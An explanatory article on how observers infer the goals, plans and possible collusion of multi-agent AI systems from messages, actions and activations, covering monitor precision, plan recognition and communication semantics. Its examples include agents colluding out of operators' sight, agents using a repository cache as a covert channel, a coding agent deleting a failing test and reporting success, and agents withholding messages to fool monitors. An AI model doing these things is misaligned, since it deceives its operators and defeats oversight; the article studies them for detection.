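# Inferring the intentions and state of multi-agent AI systems from their communications

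## What can an observer of AI agents see, and what can be inferred from it?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece) that uses tools to carry out a task. The model runs in a loop. In each turn, it reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a call to a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, and the tool's output is added to the conversation before the next turn (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The transcript of an agent's run records its actions, their results and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

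A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange information or share resources while they work. Their work leaves traces, including messages, network traffic, edited files, and the numbers that each model computes internally. People study these traces to learn whether the agents still pursue the task the operator set, what they are likely to do next, and whether some of them collude, which means cooperating toward a goal the operator did not approve and hiding it from the operator. Checking the agents one at a time may miss collusion. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a list of research that the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, wants to fund, includes collusion among the risks that arise at the level of a whole population of agents. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) write in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that each message can look harmless and only the overall pattern reveals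 the collusion.

### A small team and its channels

Suppose an online shop's checkout page charges some customers twice. The shop's engineer, who is the operator here, assigns the repair to three agents. A lead divides up the work, a coder changes the program, and a reviewer decides whether the change is good enough to go live. This arrangement follows an experimental feature of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The feature's manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes a team as a lead, its teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. The lead creates tasks, teammates claim them, and each task is pending, in progress or completed.

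A channel is any medium through which one agent's output can reach another. The channels in the shop's team include the mailboxes, the task list and the program's files, which the coder writes and the reviewer reads. Each agent works from its own context, the text its model receives as input, so the coder does not automatically see what the reviewer has found. If the coder starts to act on one of the reviewer's findings, it either received the finding through a channel or reached it independently. An observer who knows all the channels can check whether the finding passed through one of them.

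*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the pattern of who can communicate with whom, and Ω is the set of rules by which a coordinator, if there is one, combines and overrides their work. Pramod and colleagues represent a single message as a triple of sender, receiver and content. An observer may still be able to see the sender and receiver when the content is hidden.

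The pattern C varies. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a common division of systems into four types: layered, centralized, decentralized and those with a shared pool of messages. The shop's team is mostly centralized, which helps an observer because the lead has to keep track of everyone. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing faults in agent systems, treats the coordinator's messages as a compact summary of the whole system's state: what is finished, what has failed and how the strategy has changed. In a system without a coordinator, this information is scattered, and some of it may never appear in a message. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) points out that agents that write software together also share progress through the state of the files.

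Operators do not always know every channel their agents can use to communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used a software repository's cache as a message board.

### Five kinds of evidence, four observers

The content of a message is what the sender tells the recipient. In the shop's team, the coder might tell the reviewer that a repeated payment request caused the double charge. Content is usually in ordinary language, though researchers have also built systems in which models pass each other internal vectors, called latent messages. Metadata is everything else about the message, such as its sender, recipient, time and length. Traffic analysis is inference from metadata alone, and it is the only option for someone who intercepts encrypted traffic.

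Chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before it acts or answers. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read particular properties from them. Actions are an agent's tool calls, such as changing a file, running a command or giving an approval.

These kinds of evidence can disagree. The coder may report that all tests pass when its command log shows that it first deleted the test that failed. Pramod and colleagues found a large gap of this sort in about 6,200 transcripts of single agents under attack. When a malicious instruction reached the agent inside a tool's output, such as an email, monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful runs from harmless ones almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Monitors that judged the content of the conversation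 did hardly better than chance (0.52). The transcripts were simulated, with one model playing both the agent and its tools, so the exact figures may not carry over to real deployments.

Which evidence is at hand depends on who is looking.

| Observer | Content | Metadata | Chain of thought | Activations | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, on known channels | Yes | If the model's provider shows it | Only if the operator runs the model itself | Yes |
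| Invited investigator | What the host hands over | What the host hands over | What the host hands over | Only by special arrangement | Records of them |
| Eavesdropper on the network | No, if the traffic is encrypted | Yes | No | No | Indirectly, through timing and volume |
| Outsider | Only what is public | Little | No | No | Only public results |

The operator's view is the best of the four but still incomplete. In Anthropic's product the user can open any teammate's transcript, but a customer who rents a model over the internet does not receive its activations. Researchers who design monitors also withhold evidence on purpose to imitate a realistic blind spot. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a question in public for four rounds and then voted. Their monitor received each public message and the activations behind it, but not the private channel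 between colluding agents or any agent's instructions.

An invited investigator depends on the host for evidence. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the July incident. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. They could request more data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not question the main model involved. The transcripts did not show when individual actions took place, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what they published.

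An eavesdropper on the shop's network would see bursts of encrypted data between the agents and the company that hosts the model. An outsider would see a repaired checkout page and, if the shop publishes its code, perhaps the coder's change and the reviewer's comment on it.

### What the observer tries to infer

It helps to distinguish an agent's goals, plans, decisions and state. A goal is an outcome the agent acts to bring about, such as a checkout page that charges only once. A plan is a sequence of steps toward the goal, often divided among agents, such as finding the fault, changing the code, reviewing the change and releasing it. A decision is a choice among available actions, such as the reviewer's choice to approve the change. A state is an agent's condition at a given moment, such as knowing which line of code is faulty or being uncertain whether the repair works. Knowledge here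 means only that the information is available to the model and affects what it does. Uncertainty also shows in behaviour, for example when the reviewer runs the same test twice or gives different answers to the same question.

An agent's instructions are not the same as its goal. Mohsin and Rahman privately invited agents to collude and told them that the choice was theirs. By the study's main criterion, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused, all on the same prompt. The outcome doesn't establish what an agent decided either. In the runs where agents were plainly ordered to collude, the colluders all voted for their target in only 412 of 1,000 attempts, so an observer who counted only successes would have missed more than half of the attempts.

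### Intent without a theory of mind

Asking what agents intend need not assume that they have minds like ours, because several authors have defined intent through behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For an agent that chose action a over a′, V(a) is how good a is by the agent's own standard, and V(a′ | o) is how good a′ would be if outcome o were certain to follow from it. The agent intended o if V(a′ | o) ≥ V(a).

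Their example is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbour's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he had been certain to get the money without it. Although he foresaw the car's destruction, it was a side-effect, because he would have lit the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed anyway. The same reasoning applies to the coding agent that deleted a failing test. An observer can rerun the agent from the same point, with the tests set to pass whether or not it deletes anything. If it now leaves the test alone, it had deleted the test to get a pass. If it still deletes the test, it had some other reason, perhaps an order to clear out old tests.

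The definition also covers intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee intends to obtain the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. When an agent acts for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Under this definition, an agent cannot intend a result that it does not expect its action to have.

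The behavioural test has two practical difficulties. First, Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences only if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it would choose well under every change of circumstances they consider. Language models are not that reliable, and their outputs are partly random, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Second, the test requires someone to change the situation and run the agent again. Neither an eavesdropper nor an outsider can do this, and the investigators at OpenAI could not do it with the main model.

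Observers who have only records can ask a weaker set of questions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports four conditions from Hal Ashton, whose definitions of intent for AI systems are inspired by criminal law: the system had alternatives, it could observe whether the result occurred, it foresaw that its action would cause the result, and the result benefited it. An observer may be able to check the first two from a transcript, and a chain of thought may provide evidence about the third. The fourth is hard to establish without knowing what the system was optimising. Courts work under similar limits. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been a simple report on inner mental states, and that courts routinely infer or impute it.

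Even with a behavioural definition, an observer can read too much into a striking quotation. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming by AI systems with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers attributed human traits too freely and relied on anecdotes. The natural remedy is to decide in advance what would show collusion, then measure how often a method detects it and how often it raises a false alarm.

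### How accuracy is measured

A monitor is a person or program that scores communications or activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its recall is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. Suppose a monitor judges each message separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless 50-message conversations. Mohsin and Rahman avoid this problem by setting the threshold for their live alarm so that only a chosen fraction of honest discussions would trigger it at any point.

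AUROC summarises a monitor's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random real case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it includes thresholds that would produce more false alarms than people could review, it can rank monitors wrongly for practical use. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee test, a probe built with a previously published method had an AUROC of 0.78, and a language model that read only the public discussion had 0.67. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 6% of the attempts and the language model caught 25%.

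Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and it depends on how common real cases are. Take 10,000 conversations of which 10 are collusive, and a monitor with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless conversations, which is about 100. Of 109 alarms, 9 are real, or about 8%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, in which π is the share of real cases:

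precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

If one in a thousand conversations is collusive (π = 0.001), the monitor's precision is 0.083. If a tenth were collusive, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.91. At the original rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real.

Few published tests reflect conditions in which attacks or failures are rare. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then ran their own tests of detectors of hijacked agents. When 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector had a precision of only 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each true one, although its AUROC was 0.879. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99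 for its detectors of failed runs, on data in which 87% of the runs had failed. By the paper's calculation, the combined detector's expected precision at a false-alarm rate of 10% drops to 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and to 0.06 if 1% do.

A precision of 8% can still be useful. The shop's engineer, or a larger company with 10,000 conversations to check, would read only the 109 flagged ones and find 9 of the 10 that are collusive. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Rereading a flagged conversation takes a few minutes, but a monitor that shut down the team at every alarm would stop eleven innocent teams for each guilty one.

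The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same outside the laboratory. Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure, because a rate of 0.1% amounts to only about four alarms in 3,894 harmless discussions. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless case. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious, the precision of the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. Performance can fall further in a new setting. Many tests are closed-world tests, in which every case belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on, and this isn't guaranteed in deployment. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of agent records ranked the records of a second collection better than chance, although one reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second.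 A language model with fixed instructions, trained on neither collection, reached 0.930 on the second. With its own rule for raising alarms, about nine in ten of its alarms would still be false if 2% of sessions were attacks.

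## How can a team's plan be worked out from its routine messages?

Plan recognition means inferring what an agent is trying to do, and how far it has got, from its observable actions. The observer starts with a description of the plans the agent might be following and looks for the plan, and the point within it, that best explains those actions. When agents run on separate machines, their messages are often the only actions visible from outside. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Overseer, a system that infers the state of a whole team from the messages its members already send each other. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe call this method overhearing.

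The alternative, having every agent report its state to the observer, can require many more messages than a team normally sends. The team of 11 agents that Kaminka and colleagues studied normally sent about 100 messages in a 15-minute run. Regular state reports would have taken about 50,000, and reports on changes alone about 2,000. Reporting would also have meant altering programs that several laboratories had already installed.

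### The evacuation team and its plan library

In a simulation, the team had to evacuate civilians from a threatened place. A human commander entered the locations of the civilians and safe areas. Eight simulated helicopter pilots flew the mission, a route planner plotted their routes, and an information agent looked up threats along the way. Four research groups had written these programs separately, before anyone thought of combining them. They were conventional programs, and a shared set of rules determined when they sent each other messages.

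Overseer relied mainly on a plan library, a tree of about 40 plans. The top of the tree is the whole evacuation, which divides into stages such as processing orders and executing the mission. These divide further, down to steps that a single agent carries out, and links between the steps give their order. A second tree shows who belongs to which team. The transport helicopters and the escort helicopters, for example, are two subteams of a larger team. Each plan is assigned to a team. Neither tree had to be built for Overseer, because the operator had already written both to make the agents work together. An agent's state is a path through the plan tree, for instance from the evacuation to the mission, to the manoeuvres at the landing zone, to the transport helicopters' part in them.

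The messages announce that a plan has started or ended. In one logged message, the agent that handles the commander's input tells the whole team to stop working out how many helicopters it needs. In another, a helicopter's software commits the escorts to preparing for the mission. Even a truthful announcement can leave doubt about the team's state. The step of landing troops occurs twice in the tree, once to pick people up and once to drop them off, so a message that it has begun could refer to either. A message that a step has ended often doesn't show which step comes next.

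The greater difficulty is that there are few messages. The rules limited communication to avoid flooding the network, so the team sent on average one message for every 20 changes in its members' states. Some agents sent only one or two in a whole run. Overseer still had to estimate every agent's state at every moment.

### From messages to probabilities

For each step in the tree, Overseer keeps a probability that the agent is now executing it. When a message arrives, Overseer takes it as certainly true. If the message fits several places in the tree, Overseer divides the probability among them according to its earlier beliefs and to how often agents reached each place with a message of that kind. When no message arrives, it moves the probabilities forward in time. For this it needs three quantities, which can come from records of earlier runs:

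- λ_X is one divided by the average duration of step X. The chance that X ends in the next unit of time is 1 − e^(−λ_X). A step that lasts 60 seconds on average has a 1.7% chance of ending in any given second, however long it has already lasted.
- π_XY is the chance that step Y follows when X ends.
- μ_XY is the chance that someone sends a message when the team moves from X to Y.

If X has ended and no one has sent a message, the probability that the agent has moved on to Y is

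P(Y | X ended, no message) = (1 − μ_XY) π_XY / Σ_Z (1 − μ_XZ) π_XZ

where the sum covers every step Z that can follow X. Suppose that two steps are equally likely to come next, and that agents announce the first nine times in ten and the second one time in ten. Silence then leaves the first with a probability of only 0.1. If agents announce every possible next step without fail, silence means that none of them has begun. Overseer could often use this. It was hard to predict which helicopter would report the end of a flight, but easy to predict that one of them would, so as long as no report came, the team was still flying.

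### Silence as evidence

The same reasoning works for the online shop's repair team. Suppose that the engineer has two hypotheses about the coder. Under plan A, the coder is making a small correction and will soon ask for a review. Under plan B, it is rewriting the whole payment module, which takes longer and gives it less to write about. Judging by earlier jobs, the engineer gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Then ten minutes pass without a message. A silence that long has a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B. By Bayes' rule, the engineer multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the silence and divides by the total:

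P(B | silence) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

B is now the more likely plan, although the coder has sent nothing. If the coder stays silent for another ten minutes and the same chances apply, the probability of B rises to about 0.79.

The inference depends on seeing every message. Suppose the coder sends at most one message in the first ten minutes under either plan, and one message in ten never reaches the engineer's log. An empty log then has a probability of 0.28 under A and 0.64 under B, and the probability of B ends at 0.49 instead of 0.56. A channel the engineer doesn't know about has a similar effect, but the engineer can't correct for it.

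Kaminka and colleagues tested the effect of lost messages on three of their recorded runs. They hid a random 10% of the messages from Overseer and lowered its confidence in each expected message from 1 to 0.9. Accuracy fell by less than 8% in two of the runs and by slightly more than 10% in the third. The test was mild because the losses were random and Overseer's confidence setting matched the rate of loss. An agent that chose which messages to keep out of the log could reduce accuracy further.

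### Assuming that teammates agree

The first version of Overseer tracked each agent separately, using only the messages that agent had sent. It identified the correct state less than 4% of the time. With so few messages, it had to rely on average durations, which were unreliable. A flight could take from 15 seconds to almost two minutes, depending on the route, and when the route planner crashed, the other agents waited for an answer it never sent.

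Kaminka and colleagues improved on this by treating a message as evidence about its recipients as well as its sender. They assumed the team was coherent, meaning that its members agree on which joint plan they are carrying out. If one transport helicopter announces that it has begun transport operations, Overseer infers that the other transports have begun too. It also infers that the escorts have reached the landing zone and begun their own part there, because transport operations are part of the landing-zone manoeuvres, which the transports and escorts carry out together. In the shop's team, if the reviewer announced that it had started reviewing the change, this would likewise indicate that the coder had finished it.

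Coherence also reduces the number of possibilities. If each of N agents could be at any of M steps, there are M^N combinations, but at most M in which all the agents are at the same step. With 11 agents and 10 steps, this reduces 100 billion combinations to at most 10. Overseer could therefore keep a single tree for the whole team instead of one per agent. In *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams* (2001), an earlier paper on the system, the single tree needed 66 nodes, compared with 726 for separate trees.

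Because Overseer uses a single tree for the whole team, it cannot represent a team that disagrees. If one helicopter has moved on to the landing zone while another still follows the old flight plan, no hypothesis in the tree describes the situation. Overseer can detect many such failures, because a message then refers to a step that the team should not have reached, but it cannot represent what went wrong. This limitation hardly mattered for displaying a mission's progress, but it matters a great deal to an observer looking for collusion, who needs to consider that an agent may have quietly dropped the team's plan. Overseer assumes that no agent has.

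### How accurate was it?

Kaminka and colleagues tested the versions of Overseer on ten runs of 10 to 20 minutes. At 22 to 45 points in each run, they compared the hypothesis that Overseer rated most likely with the team's actual state.

Using coherence alone, and choosing at random among the remaining hypotheses, raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points over tracking agents separately. Adding durations raised it further. Adding predictions of when the team would send a message, instead of durations, worked better still in almost every run. The predictions often left only one or two hypotheses, while the version with durations had to choose among 10 to 20. The full system combined all three and beat every simpler version in every run, with an accuracy between 72% and 97% and an average of 84%. *A Fly on the Wall* (2000) describes a predecessor, Eavesdropper, in which predicting messages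 cut the errors in one run by slightly more than half.

In two of the ten runs, the message predictions did worse than the durations. Several agents had crashed or stopped responding in those runs, and their teammates sent messages about the failure instead of the usual ones. Overseer had learned its predictions from successful runs. A model of a team's normal messages is thus least reliable during failures, when an operator most needs it.

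For comparison, five people new to the task worked from printed copies of the messages from three of the runs, together with both trees and the average durations, with no time limit. They averaged about 60%, and less than 70% even on their best run. An expert scored at least 15 points higher than the novices. Overseer beat the expert on two of the three runs and did much worse on the third. The expert was Kaminka himself, who already knew those runs, so the comparison, if anything, favored him. But with one expert, five novices and a single application, it gives only a rough idea of how hard the task is.

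### Which assumptions fail for language models?

Overseer relies on several assumptions besides coherence: the agents tell each other the truth, they do not encrypt their messages or otherwise prevent overhearing, and the plan library is correct. Kaminka and colleagues justified these by pointing out that the team's own operator runs the monitor. That still justifies the assumption about encryption when the operator controls the channels, as the shop's engineer does, but not when the monitor is run by an eavesdropper on the network. The other assumptions are much harder to justify for agents built on language models.

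An observer usually has no plan library. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) describes how such systems typically work: at each step, a planning agent looks at the request, the evidence gathered so far and the history, then writes a new intermediate goal and an action to reach it. Because the plan forms during the run, the observer has no finished tree to consult beforehand. The observer also cannot assume that the agents reuse familiar plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on newly made planning problems whose solutions could not have been in the training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. The task list in the shop's team partly substitutes for a library, but the lead can rewrite it at any time, and an agent can do things that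 are not on it.

*CooperBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents work together, finds that agents often break their commitments and misjudge what their partners are doing, even after they have told each other their plans. *AECP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for such agents, summarises the causes. Sometimes an agent learns of its partner's plan but works as if it had not. Sometimes it promises a change and never makes it, while its partner builds on the change as if it existed. In other cases the agents never share the information they need to make a joint decision.

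Broken promises would mislead Overseer badly. If the shop's coder promises to block repeated payment requests and the reviewer replies that it will test the block next, an observer who assumes coherence will conclude that the repair is nearly finished. The program's files may show that the coder never started. The analysis in *CooperBench* covers only failed runs, so it provides evidence of how coherence breaks down but not how often.

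Some agents that share work have no joint plan. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) examines two programmers who each give their own coding agent a separate task on the same program. By default, each agent sees only its own requirement. The agents have to produce one program that satisfies both, but an observer who learned that one agent had reached the testing stage could infer almost nothing about the other.

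Messages can also be false without any intent to deceive. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), agents in a simulated environment mentioned objects that appeared in neither the sender's nor the recipient's record of their surroundings. Overseer would have taken such a message as certain, and coherence would then have spread the error to the whole team. An observer of language models has to allow some chance that each message is wrong and check messages against actions where possible. Deliberately insincere messages are harder to detect, because the sender may have made them fit the visible actions.

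A shortage of messages is less of a problem with these agents, but more messages do not always bring more information. When messages were free, the agents in the same study repeatedly sent identical status updates. Silence is also harder to interpret. The evacuation team wrote to each other according to fixed rules, so Overseer could learn when to expect a message, but a language model decides when to write unless its instructions specify this. The engineer's figures of 0.2 and 0.6 would have to come from earlier runs of the same model with similar instructions, and they might no longer hold after the provider updated the model.

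### Recognising goals without a plan library

A language model can supply some of the knowledge that Overseer took from its library. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023) models an outside observer of a small team in a grid-shaped simulated world, where one agent instructs another in ordinary English. GPT-3 estimated how likely the instruction would be under each possible goal, and the observer combined these estimates with the team's movements by Bayes' rule. Using the instructions as well as the movements made the inference faster and less uncertain. The observer's conclusions correlated at 0.96 with those of people who saw the same scenes, though people can also misjudge a team's goal. The method assumes that the agents act and communicate rationally.

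*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) extends this kind of model to account for silence. At each moment, the model treats the choice to speak or stay silent as an observation, with its own probability under each goal, as in the example of the silent coder. The method infers the goals of a person whom an AI assistant is helping. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) also infers the goals of human users, but doesn't require the possible goals to be listed in advance.

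Neither paper covers inferring AI agents' plans from the agents' own conversation. Investigators have done this after the fact, notably for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Kaminka and colleagues scored their inferences about the evacuation team against known answers, but no one seems to have published a similar test for inferences from AI agents' conversation.

The closest recent measurements use actions instead of messages. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) had four language models pick an agent's goal from a list of possible goals (about 14 on average). Each model received a formal description of a simple world and part of the sequence of actions the agent had taken. The researchers compared the models with a conventional method based on landmarks, which are actions an agent must take to reach a given goal. The method scores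 each goal by the share of its landmarks that have already occurred.

| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions visible | Correct with all actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B's apparent lead when evidence is scarce is partly an effect of the scoring. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated joint most likely. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B named almost five goals on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o hardly improved as more actions became visible, which suggests that its answers were based on the usual goals of agents in such a world rather than on what this agent had done. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, used the additional evidence, but in the world with the longest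 plans it found the goal only 54% of the time even when it saw every action. The task Gusmão and colleagues set was also easier than working from overheard messages, because every observed action had really happened and the true goal was always on the list.

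## Can an observer check that agents mean what they say?

Overseer treated every message as true. In the 1990s, designers of languages for software agents tried to require truthfulness through rules for when an agent may send each kind of message. An agent could report a fact, for example, only if it believed it. An observer who could check that agents followed this rule would not need to assume they were honest.

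### Defining a message by what its sender believes

The languages were meant to give agents built by different organisations a common way to exchange facts and requests. Labrou, Finin and Peng counted two fully specified languages, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and one from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body formed in 1996. A message in FIPA's language has a type, a sender, a recipient and some content. In the online shop's team, the coder might send the reviewer a message of type "inform" with the content "all tests pass".

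The designers took the types from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action. Asking someone to open a window and reporting that it is open are different actions, though both concern the same window. The designers defined each type by describing the sender's mind. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* tied KQML's message types to "cognitive" states of the agents. Under such a definition, the coder uses "inform" correctly only if it believes that all tests pass. If it sends the message while believing that they fail, it breaks the rule even if they pass.

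Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether anyone could enforce the rule that a sender must believe what it reports. He called a definition verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), he restates the argument, treating the rule as a program specification. Checking the rule then means proving that the program believes the content whenever it sends an "inform" message. This requires a way to read beliefs off a program's memory and instructions, and nobody knew how to do that for the beliefs and intentions in FIPA's definitions. Even an observer with the complete program could not carry out the check, and one who saw only the messages would have less evidence.

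Wooldridge's own proposal replaced belief with a form of knowledge that has a definition in terms of the program. An agent's local state consists of its memory and its current place in its program. Agent i knows φ at time u if φ is true at every time v when the agent is in the same local state:

K_i φ holds at u if and only if φ holds at every v with s_i(v) = s_i(u)

Suppose the coder sets a marker in its memory only after a test run without failures. If nobody else can change the program's files, the tests pass whenever the marker is set, so the coder knows that they pass. If the reviewer can also edit the files, the tests may later fail while the coder's memory stays the same. The coder then doesn't know that they pass, and it may not send the message.

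This rule is stricter than sincerity, because honest mistakes break it too. To check it, the observer needs the programs of all the agents, since any of them might make φ false. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) showed how to automate such checks with model checking, which verifies whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification. Their agents were written in a language that represents beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. A language model has no labelled store of beliefs to inspect, and nobody can list all the circumstances in which it might receive the same input.

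### Defining a message by what its sender owes

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh proposed a test that doesn't depend on the sender's mental state. He argued that communication is public, so its meaning should be too. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not they meant to. In Singh's system, each message creates three commitments, adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A commitment is written C(x, y, G, p), which means that agent x is answerable to agent y, within the group G, for p being true.

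| Message from x to y | Commitment about the facts | Commitment about x's mind | Commitment about x's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform that p | p is true | x believes p | x has reason to know p |
| Promise that p | p will come about | x intends to bring p about | x is able to bring p about |
| Permit p | p may come about | x does not intend to prevent p | x has the authority to release y from any duty to the contrary |

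An observer can check the first kind of commitment without a model of the sender. For example, if the coder reports that all tests pass, the engineer can run them. The commitment about the sender's mind is still as hard to check as before. Singh concedes that agents in an open system, where members come from different owners, cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere, although contradictory statements may reveal that it is not.

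In Singh's logic, the sender promises that something will happen eventually, so no finite record can show that the sender broke the promise. Wooldridge's 1999 language avoids this problem because its "commit" message obliges the sender to act before a stated condition becomes true. If the coder commits to blocking repeated payment requests before the change goes live, it has broken its promise once the change goes live without the block.

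Agents built on language models usually write plain English, which does not label a message as a promise. An observer has to decide whether "I'll handle the payment tests" is a commitment, a suggestion or a prediction. In KQML and FIPA's language, each message stated its type, so the observer did not have to work it out. An operator could make commitments explicit again by requiring agents to record them in a fixed format, perhaps in the shared task list.

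Even when an agent has clearly broken a commitment, the reason is still uncertain. The coder may never have meant to write the block, or it may have lost track of the promise as its context filled up. The engineer knows that the coder is unreliable, but not what it was trying to do.

### One record, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They were concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof uses no facts about people. Suppose the shop's reviewer approves a change that still charges some customers twice. Two explanations fit:

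- The reviewer wants a correct checkout page and checks changes badly.
- The reviewer wants the faulty change to go live and checks changes well.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. Behaviour π is the agent's choice in every possible situation, and a pair (p, R) explains it if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The observer in the theorem already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation of the same kind cannot help identify R.

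When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that this preference picks out absurd pairs. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows π by habit. In another, it wants to do exactly what it does at each moment. In the third, it wants to avoid everything it does and always makes the worst choice by its own standard. All three are about as simple as an explanation can be, because a few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of them. The exact opposite of the true pair, (−p, −R), is almost as simple as the true pair, since it adds only two minus signs.

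A sensible explanation of human behaviour is probably longer, because it has to specify many particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it. Their whole result also assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. The argument about length may be weaker for an agent with a narrow task and few quirks, but the problem of the opposite pair remains.

The theorem still applies when an observer asks the agent, because an answer is also behaviour. A careless reviewer would sincerely write "I approved the change because it is correct", and a saboteur would write the same sentence as cover. Similarly, an agent that announces a harmful plan may want the result, or it may be following the tone of the conversation without any tendency to act on what it wrote.

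### Ways to narrow the explanations

Because people often agree when they judge one another's goals, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Their paper calls these normative assumptions. A common one in machine learning is that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they choose higher-value actions more often, with probability proportional to e^V for an action of value V. A noisily rational reviewer that wanted a correct page would sometimes approve a bad change, but ten such approvals in a row would suggest another goal. This assumption is misleading when mistakes are systematic. A reviewer that wanted a correct page but never tested for repeated payments would approve all ten changes if each had that fault.

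To separate these cases, the engineer could put the same fault into a different agent's change. If the reviewer catches it there but keeps missing it in the coder's work, a general blind spot no longer explains the approvals. The theorem still applies, because a planner that is careless only with the coder's changes would also fit the results. But the experiment is informative if the engineer assumes that the reviewer's skill does not depend on who wrote the code, which is a much weaker assumption than general rationality. Such experiments are easier with software than with people, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

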